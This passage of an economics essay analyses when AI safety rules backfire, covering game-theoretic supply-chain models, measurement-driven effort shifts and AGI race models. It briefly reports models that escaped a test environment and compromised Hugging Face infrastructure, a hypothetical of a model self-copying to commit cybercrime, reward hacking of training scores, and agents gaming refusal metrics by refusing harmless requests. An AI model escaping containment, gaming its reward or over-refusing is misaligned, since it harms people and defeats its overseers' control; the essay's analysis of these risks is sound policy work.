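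Some supporters of regulation share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants rules but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to decide them. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against letting companies form a "safety cartel", and Kristy Loke of King's College London calls the timing suspicious because cheaper Chinese models are undercutting American ones. Both also believe the labs' safety concerns are genuine.

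The evidence for this explanation is mostly about motive and timing. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei's latest essay came eleven days later. But The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, which is hostile to his proposals, reports that he asked the Senate for a testing and auditing regime in 2023, long before the listing.

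Antoni also objects that the labs could slow down whenever they like. They could, but a firm with a commitment problem loses if it acts alone, just as the model maker loses when it keeps its promise and the builder doesn't. In September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed that no lab had named a model it would delay. Anthropic has since delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News, while continuing smaller-scale research. This is some evidence of sincerity, since the delay holds back Anthropic and not its rivals, but six weeks may also be a small sacrifice for political goodwill.

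Firms may also back a mild rule to avoid a strict one. Laufer and colleagues describe how ride-hailing and delivery platforms spent record sums campaigning for California's Proposition 22, which gave drivers modest minimum benefits but classified them as contractors instead of employees. This motive seems weaker for federal AI rules now, because President Trump rejects the need for new ones, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026).

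All of these explanations predict that a lab will publicly support regulation in general, so such support can't distinguish between them. A better test would be a bill that binds every capable developer but pays for small firms' audits. A lab that mainly wants to bind its rivals loses nothing from the subsidy and should still support the bill, while one that mainly wants to burden newcomers should lose interest or lobby against it. A bill that exempted small firms would be a poorer test, because a lab that sincerely feared being overtaken would also object to exempting a small but capable competitor.

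Investors' reactions could also help distinguish the commitment explanation from the entry-barrier explanation. Both predict that Anthropic's shares would rise on news that such a law had become more likely, but only the entry-barrier explanation predicts that small developers would lose value because of their compliance costs. Nobody appears to have run either test.

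## How firms divide spending between safety and performance

In the worked example, safety is the only thing a firm can improve. Real developers also spend money on performance, such as making clinical notes more complete or covering more languages, and a safety rule may change how they split their budgets. The larger game from Laufer and colleagues includes both safety and performance. A safety floor can lower performance, raise it or leave it unchanged in that game, depending on how work on one affects the cost of work on the other.

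### The game with two attributes

The order of moves stays the same, but each firm now makes two choices at once. The model maker builds a model with performance $\alpha_0$ and safety $\beta_0$, and the builder raises these to $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_1$. Customers pay $r_\alpha$ for each unit of performance and $r_\beta$ for each unit of safety. The product therefore earns $r_\alpha\alpha_1+r_\beta\beta_1$, which the firms split according to the revenue share $\delta$. A firm that adds $a$ units of performance and $b$ units of safety pays

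$$c_{\alpha\alpha}a^2+2c_{\alpha\beta}ab+c_{\beta\beta}b^2.$$

The first and last terms are the squared costs, and the middle term is a cross-term with coefficient $c_{\alpha\beta}$. If this coefficient is zero, a firm that works on both safety and performance pays the sum of what each would cost alone. It pays more than that sum if the coefficient is positive and less if it is negative.

Suppose a developer wants its note-taking model to invent fewer facts. It could train the model to leave out anything uncertain, but the model would then also drop some true statements, and the developer would have to do more work to make the notes complete again. In this case the cross-term is positive. The developer could instead pay doctors to correct thousands of draft notes and train the model on the corrections. The cross-term is then negative, because the same spending would make the notes both more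 accurate and more complete.

The game leaves out one way that safety and performance can conflict. In their June 2025 preprint, Laufer and colleagues mention findings that fine-tuning a model for performance can erode the safety its maker built in. The builder in the game can never lower the model's safety, so it doesn't have to spend anything to preserve it.

In the extended worked example, both prices and all the squared-cost coefficients equal 1, $\delta$ is still $1/2$, and the cross-term is $k$ for both firms. Without a rule, each firm adds $1/(4(1+k))$ of performance and the same amount of safety, so the product's performance and safety each reach $1/(2(1+k))$. With $k=0$, both levels are 0.5, and the safety level is the same as when safety was the only attribute the firms chose.

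### When a safety floor changes performance

Suppose the regulator puts a floor $\theta$ on the finished product and none on the model. If the floor forces the builder to add more safety than it would choose, the builder's best choice of performance is

$$a=\frac14-k(\theta-\beta_0).$$

Each extra unit of safety therefore costs $k$ units of performance. With a negative $k$ it adds performance instead.

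The model maker responds by dropping safety altogether, as it did in the simpler game, and adding 0.25 of performance. The finished product's performance is then $1/2-k\theta$. The table compares a floor 10 percent below the unregulated safety level with one 20 percent above it:

| Cross-term $k$ | Safety and performance without a rule | Floors that backfire | Performance, floor 10% below | Performance, floor 20% above |
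|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.00 each | 0.75 to 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 each | 0.375 to 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 each | 0.25 to 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

When the two kinds of work interfere with each other ($k=0.5$), a floor above the unregulated level makes the product safer but less capable. Opponents of safety rules usually have this trade-off in mind. A backfiring floor makes the product slightly more capable but less safe. When the two kinds of work help each other ($k=-0.5$), a backfiring floor makes the product both less safe and less capable, while a stricter floor improves both.

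At least in this example, the cross-term does not affect how far safety can fall. For any $k$ between −1 and 1, a floor backfires when it is set between three-quarters of the unregulated safety level and that level, so safety drops by at most a quarter.

Even without a cross-term ($k=0$), a strict safety floor can change performance because it can make the builder unprofitable. With a floor of 1 on the product, the builder would lose money if the model maker added only its usual performance and no safety. To keep the builder in the market, the model maker adds safety and raises performance from 0.5 to about 0.55.

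### How firms specialise

Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 games, one for each combination of 507 pairs of floors and 98 revenue shares, with the cross-term set to zero. For each pair of floors, they calculated which revenue share the firms would agree on under three bargaining rules: maximising their total profit, the product of their profits, or the profit of the worse-off firm.

In all three cases, the pattern is similar to that of the game with safety alone. A floor just below 0.5 can backfire if it falls mainly on the builder, and the firms' combined profit is highest when the floor is 0.5 for the model and 1 for the product.

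The grid is too coarse to show how common backfiring is. The product floors rise in steps of 0.05, so with an equal revenue split and no floor on the model, only two of them (0.4 and 0.45) fall inside the backfiring band. A second sweep of 105,651 pairs, in steps of 0.005, samples finely enough to trace the band, but it covers only an equal split.

In a smaller study in the first preprint, Laufer and colleagues vary the cross-term. They find that as it rises, firms generally invest less in both attributes, and eventually each firm invests in only one. In the worked example, this happens when $k$ exceeds 1. With equal prices, a firm is then indifferent between a purely safe product and a purely capable one. The unregulated firms in the study all choose performance, but this results from how the simulation breaks the tie and doesn't predict what real firms would do.

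When the cross-term (the extra cost to a firm of investing in both safety and performance) is high, a safety floor that applies only to the model leads the model maker to work on safety and the product builder to work on performance. A floor that applies only to the product reverses these roles. Laufer and colleagues call this split "divide and conquer", and it spares both firms the extra cost of doing both.

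Joint rules, which looked attractive when safety was the only attribute, can make the product perform worse. Suppose $k=0.8$ and the regulator wants a product with safety of 0.5. With a floor on the product alone, the model maker specialises in performance and the builder in safety, and the product's performance is 0.25. If the law also requires the model to reach a safety level of 0.25, both firms have to do safety work, and performance falls to 0.10 while the product's safety stays the same. Both firms earn slightly more under the joint rule than they would without a rule, whereas the product floor alone cuts the builder's profit from 0.21 to 0.125.

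### Whether the market pays for safety

Backfiring requires firms to do some safety work without a rule. A firm that is working only on performance will start on safety if

$$r_\beta>\frac{c_{\alpha\beta}}{c_{\alpha\alpha}}\,r_\alpha.$$

The left-hand side is what customers pay for the first unit of safety, and the right-hand side is how much that unit adds to the cost of the performance work, both scaled by the firm's share of revenue. With $k=0.5$ and a performance price of 1, a firm adds safety only if customers pay more than 0.5 per unit of it.

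If customers pay too little for safety, there is no safety work for a weak rule to reduce. But when the cross-term $k$ is negative, safety work makes performance cheaper, so firms do some even if customers pay nothing for safety. With $k=-0.5$ and a safety price of zero, the product reaches a safety level of 0.33, and product floors between 0.25 and 0.33 backfire.

Whether customers will pay for safety depends largely on whether accidents harm them or other people. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates accidents that harm a firm's customers from those that harm outsiders, and small, frequent accidents from rare catastrophes costing more than $100 million. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that market forces discipline firms mostly for accidents that harm customers. In the simplest economic models, buyers lower the price they will pay by the amount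 of harm they expect, so a seller of dangerous products loses revenue.

This works less well when buyers can't judge how safe a product is. A doctor who checks a draft note may notice a drug that nobody mentioned, but is less likely to notice that an allergy is missing. According to Trout, the harder safety is for consumers to see, the further firms' care tends to fall below the level that is best for society. A firm's reputation can partly make up for this, although competition weakens the effect. According to research on product liability, making firms more liable sometimes hardly changes the safety of their products. This fits the idea that markets already give firms some incentive to make products safe, but it could also mean that liability is a poor incentive.

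For AI, the evidence is mostly indirect. Abridge's tests and monitoring show that at least one company finds everyday reliability worth paying for, but they don't show how much more a hospital would pay for a safer product. Neither Trout nor Laufer and colleagues estimate that amount.

People who aren't customers can't respond to an unsafe product by refusing to buy it, so firms need another motive to protect them, such as liability. Liability motivates a firm less when the possible damage exceeds what the firm owns, because it can't lose more than it has. Trout reports strong evidence of this problem from environmental accidents, and evidence that compulsory insurance can help. A catastrophe would also hurt the reputation of the whole AI industry, but each firm bears only part of that loss, so it has a reason to leave prevention to others.

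One of Trout's hypothetical examples of a catastrophe for outsiders is an AI model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes a smaller event of this kind that has since happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were still in testing, so a floor on finished applications would not have applied, and no application builder was involved.

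I think backfiring is therefore a more serious concern for rules about everyday errors than for rules about catastrophic harm to outsiders.

Developers still make some voluntary effort to protect outsiders, because they worry about lawsuits and their reputations and because some of their staff care about the danger itself. Much of the work that makes products safer for customers also protects outsiders. If a minimum safety standard for medical products leads a model maker to cut general safety training, protection against catastrophes may therefore suffer too.

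### When safety has several parts

A product can be safe in one respect and dangerous in another. Asgari and colleagues counted both invented and missing statements in clinical notes, and either can harm a patient. If a regulator capped invented statements but didn't count missing ones, a firm could comply by training its model to leave out anything doubtful, and patients might be no better off.

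Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991 with a model of an employee who has several tasks. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) summarises their result as a shift of effort from tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. For example, a school that pays teachers according to test scores may get better scores but less curious students.

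*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that the effect depends on whether effort on one task raises or lowers the marginal cost of effort on the other. This is the same cross-term as before, but here the tasks are two kinds of safety work.

A simplified version with one firm shows the mechanism. The firm puts effort $x$ into measured safety and $y$ into unmeasured safety, at a cost of $x^2+y^2+2kxy$. It earns $w$ for each unit of $x$ and $v$ for each unit of $y$, where $v$ might come from customers or from the firm's own conscience. It increases each effort until the next unit costs as much as it earns:

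$$w=2x+2ky,\qquad v=2y+2kx.$$

Solving these for $y$ gives

$$y=\frac{v-kw}{2(1-k^2)}.$$

If $k$ is positive, a higher reward $w$ for measured safety reduces unmeasured safety. If $k$ is zero, $w$ has no effect on it, and if $k$ is negative, unmeasured safety rises too.

A floor works in the same way. If the law requires $x$ to reach $\theta$, more than the firm would choose, then $y=v/2-k\theta$. Each unit added to the floor removes $k$ units of unmeasured safety. If one unit of unmeasured safety prevents $h$ times as much harm as one unit of measured safety, each unit added to the floor changes total safety by $1-hk$. A stricter floor therefore reduces total safety when $h$ is greater than $1/k$.

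With $w=1$, $v=0.8$ and $k=0.5$, the firm chooses measured safety $x=0.4$ and unmeasured safety $y=0.2$. If a regulator requires measured safety of at least 0.6, the firm cuts unmeasured safety to 0.1. Total safety then rises from 0.6 to 0.7 if the two kinds matter equally, but falls from 1.0 to 0.9 if the unmeasured kind matters three times as much.

This floor is 50 percent above the unregulated level, so weak rules aren't the only ones that can do damage. But the damage occurs only if the firm is already doing some unmeasured safety work. If $v$ is so small that $y$ is zero without the floor, the floor can't reduce it.

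Holmström and Milgrom advise employers to reward measured work less strongly when it competes with important work that they can't measure. A regulator could likewise set a lower floor, or it could try to measure more.

### Whether AI safety tests have this effect

Recent work on AI gives reasons to expect the problem but doesn't measure how firms respond to regulation. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* applies the multitask model to AI systems themselves. The system takes the place of the employee, and the reward model, a program that scores the system's outputs during training, replaces the employer's measurements. The paper argues that the system will inevitably exploit gaps in the score whenever the score covers fewer qualities than the developer wants. Because developers can inspect a reward model, the paper also proposes an index to predict, before release, which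 qualities training will distort and how badly.

If this is right, a compliance test could distort safety in two ways. A firm may move staff and money towards what the test covers, and training against the test may then teach the model to do well on it in ways that don't carry over to other situations. But these distortions don't necessarily reduce safety. With $k=0$ in the example above, a reward for measured safety shifts the mix towards what the regulator can see without making any kind of safety worse.

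*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) criticises tests that reduce the safety of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to a single refusal score. An agent can raise such a score by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. The paper proposes three separate measures:

- whether the agent stays competent at legitimate tasks;
- whether it shows restraint in using its powers;
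- whether it resists harmful requests because of what they mean, and not just how someone words them.

A method that raises one by lowering another would not count as an improvement. The paper also recommends that tests include ordinary ambiguous instructions as well as deliberate attacks, because it holds that most failures occur in everyday use. This argument concerns test design and is not evidence that existing tests have made agents less safe.

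The main reply is that measured and unmeasured safety often improve together. Trout notes that safety research tends to have large upfront fixed costs. Once a rule forces a firm to hire safety researchers and build testing tools, the firm can use them on other dangers at little extra cost. In the model this makes $k$ negative, so requiring a minimum level of one kind of safety also raises the other.

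Newer models that do better on several safety tests at once are weak evidence for this reply. A developer that spends more on everything, or finds a better training method, can improve all its scores even if different kinds of safety compete for effort. To estimate the cross-term, researchers would have to train similar models on the same budget, put more weight on one safety test in some of them, and then compare all the models on dangers that the test leaves out.

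The answer may also depend on how a firm complies. A firm facing a cap on invented statements could train its model on notes that doctors have corrected, which would probably reduce omissions as well. Or it could filter out every uncertain sentence, which is cheaper but would increase omissions. Filtering would be much less attractive if the regulator also counted omissions.

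## The case that a minimum standard does not lower safety investment

In Tsoy's game, a minimum standard never lowers firms' investment in safety, whether it applies to the model maker or to the application builders. This seems to contradict the backfiring theorem, which Yildirim (2026) reported in July in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*. Each result follows from its own assumptions, which differ on how a builder decides when to stop improving its product and on when the firms settle the model maker's payment.

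### A market with competing builders

The game has one model maker and at least two builders that sell competing products. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot cuts the agencies' costs, but it may give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages an agency's reputation. The firms move in this order:

1. The model maker decides how much data to collect for safety training.
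2. Each builder negotiates an access fee with the model maker.
3. Each builder decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The builders decide how much to sell.

Let $n$ be the amount of safety data the model maker uses, where $n=1$ means no additional safety training, and let $k$ be the amount a builder adds. The builder's data fit its own product, so they count in full. The model maker's data are more general, so they count only as $n^\rho$, where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. The finished product therefore has $k+n^\rho$ units of effective safety training.

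Accidents cost a builder

$$\frac{b}{(k+n^\rho)^{\eta}}$$

for each unit it sells. This is a scaling law, a formula in which errors shrink as a power of the amount of training data. With $\eta=1$, doubling the data halves the cost of accidents. The constant $b$ measures how much accidents hurt the builder. (The original notation for $\eta$ is $\beta$, which already stands for safety here.) Safety data cost the builder $\lambda$ per unit and the model maker $\lambda_p$.

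If $A$ is the profit a builder loses when its cost per sale rises by one, the builder chooses $k$ to minimise

$$\frac{Ab}{(k+n^\rho)^{\eta}}+\lambda k.$$

Each further unit of data prevents fewer accidents but costs the same, so the builder stops when the next unit would save exactly $\lambda$. This gives the investment rule

$$k^*=\max(0,\ k_m-n^\rho),\qquad k_m=\left(\frac{\eta bA}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\eta)}.$$

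The builder has a target, $k_m$, and supplies whatever the model maker has not. In an appendix, Tsoy derives a rule of the same form without assuming the scaling law, for any accident cost that falls at a diminishing rate as data increases.

The model maker bears no accident costs. It invests because a safer model saves the builders money, which lets it negotiate a higher fee. Each builder splits its gain from using the AI model with the model maker, whose share is its bargaining power, $\varphi$. If the model maker supplies one more effective unit, a builder that was topping up to its target saves $\lambda$, and under a subscription the fee it pays rises by $\varphi\lambda$. One investment raises the fees of all $m$ builders.

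### What floors do in this market

Suppose there are eight builders that pay by subscription and have as much bargaining power as the model maker ($\varphi=1/2$). Let $\rho=1/2$, $\eta=1$, $\lambda=1$, $\lambda_p=0.5$ and $Ab=100$. The AI model is worth 30 to each builder before subtracting the fee and the costs of accidents and safety data.

Each builder's target is then $\sqrt{100}=10$. If the model maker collects $n$ units of data, each of the eight builders saves $\sqrt n$, and the model maker receives half of the total savings, or $4\sqrt n$. The data cost it $0.5n$, so its net gain is highest at $n=16$. This data provides 4 effective units toward each builder's target, and each builder adds the remaining 6.

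All floors in the table are in effective units. The last column is for moderately similar products ($\gamma=0.5$, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical).

| Rule | Model maker supplies | Each builder adds | Total in each product | Model maker's profit | Change in each builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 10 | 48.5 | – |
| Product must reach 8 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 48.5 | 0 |
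| Product must reach 12 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 47.2 | −1.3 |
| Product must reach 20 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 28.5 | −6.0 |
| Model must reach 6 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 46.5 | +1.0 |
| Model must reach 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 15.2 | +2.7 |

A floor of 8 on the product changes nothing. If the model maker stopped its additional safety training, it would supply 1 effective unit, and each builder would add 9 instead of 6, with or without the law. The builders would also pay lower fees because the model would be less useful to them. The model maker would lose 12 in fees and save only 7.5 in data costs.

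A floor of 12 on the product is above the builders' target, so they have to add more. The model maker doesn't cut its own contribution, because any unit it withheld would still cost each builder 1 to replace, and half of that would come out of the model maker's fee. Tsoy proves that a floor on the product never lowers the model maker's investment.

A minimum standard can even raise safety investment. With 24 builders facing the same figures, the model maker would supply 10.6 effective units without a rule, and the builders would add nothing. Under a floor of 12 on the product, the model maker supplies all 12, because if it supplied less, each of the 24 builders would have to buy the missing data and would pay lower fees.

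Minimum standards for the model never lower the total either, but they often fail to raise it. When the law makes the model maker supply 6 units instead of 4, each builder cuts its own contribution from 6 to 4. The products are as safe as before, but the total cost is lower because the model maker spends 10 more on data while the eight builders save 16 between them. The builders could therefore profitably pay the model maker to do this without a law. According to Tsoy, they don't because each builder negotiates separately, and only after the model maker has invested. He describes this as a collective-action problem.

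A floor on the model makes products safer only if it exceeds the builders' whole target. Meeting such a floor is expensive, and the model maker loses money and leaves the market if the floor is above about 13.5. A floor on the product can reach about 28.6 before this happens. The numbers are invented, so they illustrate Tsoy's warning about strict rules but don't show how close real rules are to driving a model maker out of the market.

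### How competition changes investment

Builders invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. A builder with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, but this advantage disappears if the rivals improve as well. In the example, a builder keeps only three-tenths of its gain from fewer accidents when all eight builders improve equally. Combined profit would be highest with a target of about 5.5, but competition pushes the target to 10.

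Whether 10 is too much for society is another matter. Tsoy finds that the builders' target exceeds the level that maximises market welfare (firms' profits plus consumers' benefit from the products) if

$$\gamma^2(m-1)+\gamma>2.$$

The left-hand side is 2.25 in the example, so the target is slightly too high by this measure, and a floor of 12 on the product would lower market welfare. But a second measure in the paper's appendix also counts direct harm to consumers, which usually, but not always, strengthens the case for more safety. A builder with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more. If most harm comes from accidents that no training can prevent, the extra sales may add more harm than the extra training removes, so a rule could increase total harm even while making each product safer.

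As more builders enter, total safety training first falls and then rises. It falls because each builder sells less and has less to gain from preventing accidents, which lowers the builders' target. Meanwhile, the model maker has more customers and invests more. Total safety training starts to rise once there are enough builders for the model maker to exceed their target on its own.

The type of fee matters too. A fee per token (a short piece of text that a language model reads or writes) raises a builder's cost per sale and puts it at a disadvantage against its rivals. In the example, every 1 that a builder pays this way lowers its profit by about 1.2, so it agrees to pay less for a safer model. The model maker then supplies 3.3 effective units instead of 4, and the builders make up the difference, so the products stay at 10.

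Tsoy also sketches a market with several model makers, where builders could lower the fees they pay by threatening to switch. Safety investment would stay the same as long as switching was costly enough to keep the model makers profitable. If builders instead adopted a free open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, they would have to pay for all the additional safety training themselves. They would still reach their target of 10, but in the market with 24 builders they would lose the extra 0.6 the model maker had supplied.

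### Fines and subsidies instead of floors

A regulator can also change the builders' target directly. Fines for accidents raise $b$, and subsidies for safety data lower $\lambda$. Both increase $k_m$, but they affect profits differently. In the example with eight builders, three policies bring every product from 10 to 12:

| Policy | Model maker supplies | Each builder adds | Model maker's profit | Cost of subsidy |
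|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 12 on the product | 4 | 8 | 47.2 | 0 |
| Fines that raise accident costs by 44 percent | 4 | 8 | 32.5 | 0 |
| Subsidy of 31 percent on builders' data | 2.8 | 9.2 | 57.7 | 22.5 |

The fines cost firms more than the floor does because firms pay for the accidents that still happen, but the regulator doesn't need to know the firms' target. Even a small fine raises the target a little, whereas a floor set at 8 by mistake has no effect. This advantage depends on the regulator detecting accidents and on training being able to prevent them. Fines for unavoidable accidents make products more expensive and reduce sales, which gives firms less reason to invest in safety.

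The subsidy leads the model maker to cut its contribution from 4 to 2.8, because builders can now replace its data more cheaply and will pay less for it. Safety still rises, since the builders add more than the model maker withdraws. Subsidising the model maker would not make products safer in this market. If its data costs were halved, it would double its contribution to 8, but the builders would cut theirs to 2 and product safety would stay at 10. Tsoy finds that such a subsidy raises total safety training where builders add nothing themselves. He adds that it might also help with the collective-action problem, and that higher taxes on the firms could then pay for part of it.

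In another extension, the model maker is also liable for accidents. If the regulator moves part of the existing liability from the builders to the model maker, safety and profits don't change, because the model maker raises its fees by the amount it expects to pay. This result requires a contract that sets both the fee and the builder's safety work, so that the model maker can insist on enough of it. In the game by Laufer and colleagues, by contrast, safety depends heavily on which firm the rule binds.

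### How far the result reaches

Tsoy analyzes only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks. A builder's safety target reflects only the costs the builder itself bears, so it is low where accidents would mainly hurt other people.

The game also assumes that one kind of safety can't crowd out another. In the extension with several safety properties, each property has a separate cost to the firm, with no cross-term between them, so a rule about invented statements can never take effort away from preventing omissions. Extra safety data never make the AI model less useful either, because the game assumes that training brings it closer to a balance between safety and usefulness that the firms have already chosen. Since these are assumptions, the result can't reassure a regulator who worries that firms will train to the test.

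The result depends less on the assumption of perfect enforcement. A builder that ignored the minimum standard would still want to reach its own target, so poor enforcement would reduce the rule's benefit without making products less safe than they were before the rule. The builders in the main game are identical, but when Tsoy lets their costs differ, each has its own target.

He also assumes that access to AI gives a builder only a modest advantage and that no firm drives another out of the market. If firms could not survive without AI, he expects the builders' rule would still hold but the model maker's investment would change. He doesn't work out what a minimum standard would do in that case.

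### Why the two games disagree

Tsoy says the earlier game produces the backfiring result because it assumes quadratic costs and does not directly model competition between builders or the bargaining process. Neither paper changes these assumptions one at a time, but comparing the formulas shows which ones matter.

In the game by Laufer and colleagues, revenue rises steadily with safety, while each further unit costs the builder more. The builder therefore stops after a fixed amount of work. In the other game, data have a constant price and prevent fewer and fewer accidents, so the builder stops at a fixed level of safety. Suppose the model maker now does one effective unit less:

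| | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
| Builder's response without a rule | Replaces none of it | Replaces all of it, up to the target |
| Builder's response under a binding floor | Replaces all of it | Replaces all of it |
| Model maker's loss without a rule | $\delta r$ in revenue | $\varphi\lambda$ in fees from each builder |
| Model maker's loss under a binding floor | Nothing, unless the builder would leave | $\varphi\lambda$ in fees from each builder |

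The minimum standard changes the model maker's position a lot in the first game but hardly at all in the second. This could be because the builders behave differently or because the firms agree on the payment at a different time. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms do bargain over a revenue share, but they fix it before anyone invests.

Suppose only the payment changes in the quadratic example with one builder and $c_0=c_1=r=1$. The firms now negotiate a flat fee after the model maker has invested, and they split the builder's gain equally. The builder keeps all the revenue from its own improvements, so it adds 0.5. The model maker adds 0.25, and the product reaches 0.75 without a rule. The model maker collects a fee of 0.25 and keeps 0.1875 after paying for its safety work.

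With a floor of 0.7 on the product, the model maker could contribute nothing and leave the builder to meet the floor alone. The builder would then spend 0.49 to earn 0.7, and the model maker's fee, half of that gain, would be only 0.105. The model maker is better off investing as before. The same is true for every floor up to 0.75, because each unit the model maker withholds costs the builder at least as much to replace as it was worth without the rule. A floor of 1 raises the model maker's contribution from 0.25 to 0.33.

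A fee that depends on what the model maker has already done is enough to prevent backfiring, even though costs are still quadratic and the builder has no competitors.

This case changes only the builder's stopping rule. The revenue share is still fixed in advance, but the builder adds safety only until the product reaches a target. If the builder was already topping up to that target, a weak minimum standard never binds, so it cannot backfire. It could still backfire if the model maker was taking the product beyond the target.

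Suppose a product with safety $x$ earns $60-100/x$, which a model maker and a builder split equally. Each unit of safety costs the model maker 0.2 and the builder 1. Without a rule, the model maker supplies all 15.8 units of safety and earns 23.7. If it supplied none, the builder would supply only 7.1 and the model maker would earn 22.9. If a rule requires the product to have safety of at least 10, the model maker can supply none and earn 25, because the builder has to supply all 10. Safety then falls by more than a third, from 15.8 to 10.

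In these examples, a floor backfires only if the firms fix the model maker's payment terms before it invests and the floor makes the builder replace work that it would otherwise leave undone. Tsoy is therefore right that bargaining explains the disagreement. Quadratic costs matter only because they affect when the builder stops, and competition between builders isn't needed to prevent backfiring.

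### Which game real contracts resemble

*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) interprets the revenue share in a related game as the result of licensing and subscription arrangements. But a subscription could fit either supply-chain game, depending on when the firms agree on the price.

Suppose a developer receives a fixed percentage of the revenue from a software firm's notes product for three years, and releases several new models in that time. It could do less safety work on the next model and still collect the same percentage, as in the game by Laufer and colleagues. A contract that the firm negotiates after testing a finished model is closer to Tsoy's game. Abridge tests each new model before using it, so it could refuse to switch to a worse one or ask for a lower price.

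It is harder to say whether per-token prices fit Tsoy's game. A developer can set them after it has trained the model, which matches the game's order of events. But if it charges every customer the same list price, no individual builder negotiates. The developer then loses money from cutting safety only if builders use the model less, switch to another one, or force it to lower the price for everyone. And if a flaw shows up only after months of use, builders will have agreed to a price before they could know about it, so the fee can't reward the developer for preventing that flaw, even if the firms negotiate after the developer has invested.

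Laufer and colleagues leave fixed prices and competing builders for future work, and neither paper includes data from real contracts. Measuring how much of an improvement in the AI model reaches the finished product would help to decide between the games. If a new model invents fewer statements in its first drafts, a builder that does a fixed amount of checking passes the improvement on to doctors, but a builder with a target cuts its checking, and the finished notes contain about as many errors as before. Researchers could distinguish these cases by recording error rates before and after the builder's checks, and its spending on those checks, over several model releases.

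The other measurement is whether a less safe model earns its maker less money from the same builders. It matters more because backfiring disappeared from the quadratic example as soon as the fee depended on safety. Researchers could compare builders that agreed on a price before a model's release with builders that negotiated after testing it. An update that changed only the safety training would give the cleanest comparison, since a new model usually differs in performance too.

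## Races between developers: safety rules that leave speed free

Model makers also compete with one another, sometimes to be the first to build a far more powerful kind of AI. In such a race, a catastrophe at one lab would ruin the others too. A safety rule that makes speed less dangerous can then lead labs to go faster, which offsets part of the rule's benefit.

### The first race model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of this kind in 2016, in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build AI, and each decides how much safety to sacrifice for speed. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, points out that the model assumes only one team succeeds and only that team's safety choice affects whether there is a catastrophe. A careful team is therefore less likely to win, and its care reduces the risk only if it wins.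 According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, the model shows that each team can rationally cut its safety investment even when the resulting risk of a global calamity is high.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams may take more risk when they know more about each other's progress. But as *Racing to Ruin* (2026) notes, each team in their model chooses only once, so it cannot watch its rivals and respond.

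### Splitting a budget between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources, such as computing power, between speed, which raises its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the risk that AGI, once built, leads to a catastrophe that harms every firm.

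Firms in this model may race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 150 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent. Building AGI is worth 50 − 75 = −25 to the firm. But if a rival builds an equally dangerous system, the firm gets −75. A firm that expects its rivals to go ahead is therefore 50 better off winning than losing, although all the firms would be better off if nobody built AGI. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

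This is the commitment problem between rival labs that could explain why Amodei asks for rules on companies like his own.

More firms make the race riskier because each one puts a larger share of its resources into speed. The likely reason, as in the 2016 model, is that a firm's safety work matters only if that firm wins, and it wins less often when it has more rivals. Splitting the same total resources among more firms therefore shifts some of those resources from safety to speed.

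The number of firms also determines whether a cap on compute lowers the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives. Below a critical number of firms, AGI has a positive expected value for them, and giving each firm more resources lowers the risk, so a cap would raise it. Above that number, AGI has a negative expected value for the firms, more resources raise the risk, and a cap lowers it. A cap delays AGI in both cases.

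The sign probably changes because firms want AGI sooner in one case and later in the other. If AGI is worth having, a firm that is short of compute skimps on safety to avoid a long wait. With more compute, it can invest in safety without waiting as long. If firms would rather AGI never arrived, holding back at least postpones the harm, but it achieves less when rivals have plenty of compute, because AGI will then come soon whatever one firm does.

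With few firms, then, a cap on compute can backfire in the strict sense, by making AGI less safe when it arrives than it would have been without the cap. The delay might still be valuable if people outside the firms used the time to prepare. It is hard to tell whether the real industry is above or below the critical size. The answer depends on how dangerous the labs think AGI is and how much they expect to gain from winning. Observing that they are racing doesn't help, because firms race in both cases.

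If fewer competitors mean less risk, regulation that protects large labs, as critics complain it does, could make the race safer. A rule with high fixed costs could have this effect by driving out small developers, though customers might pay higher prices as a result.

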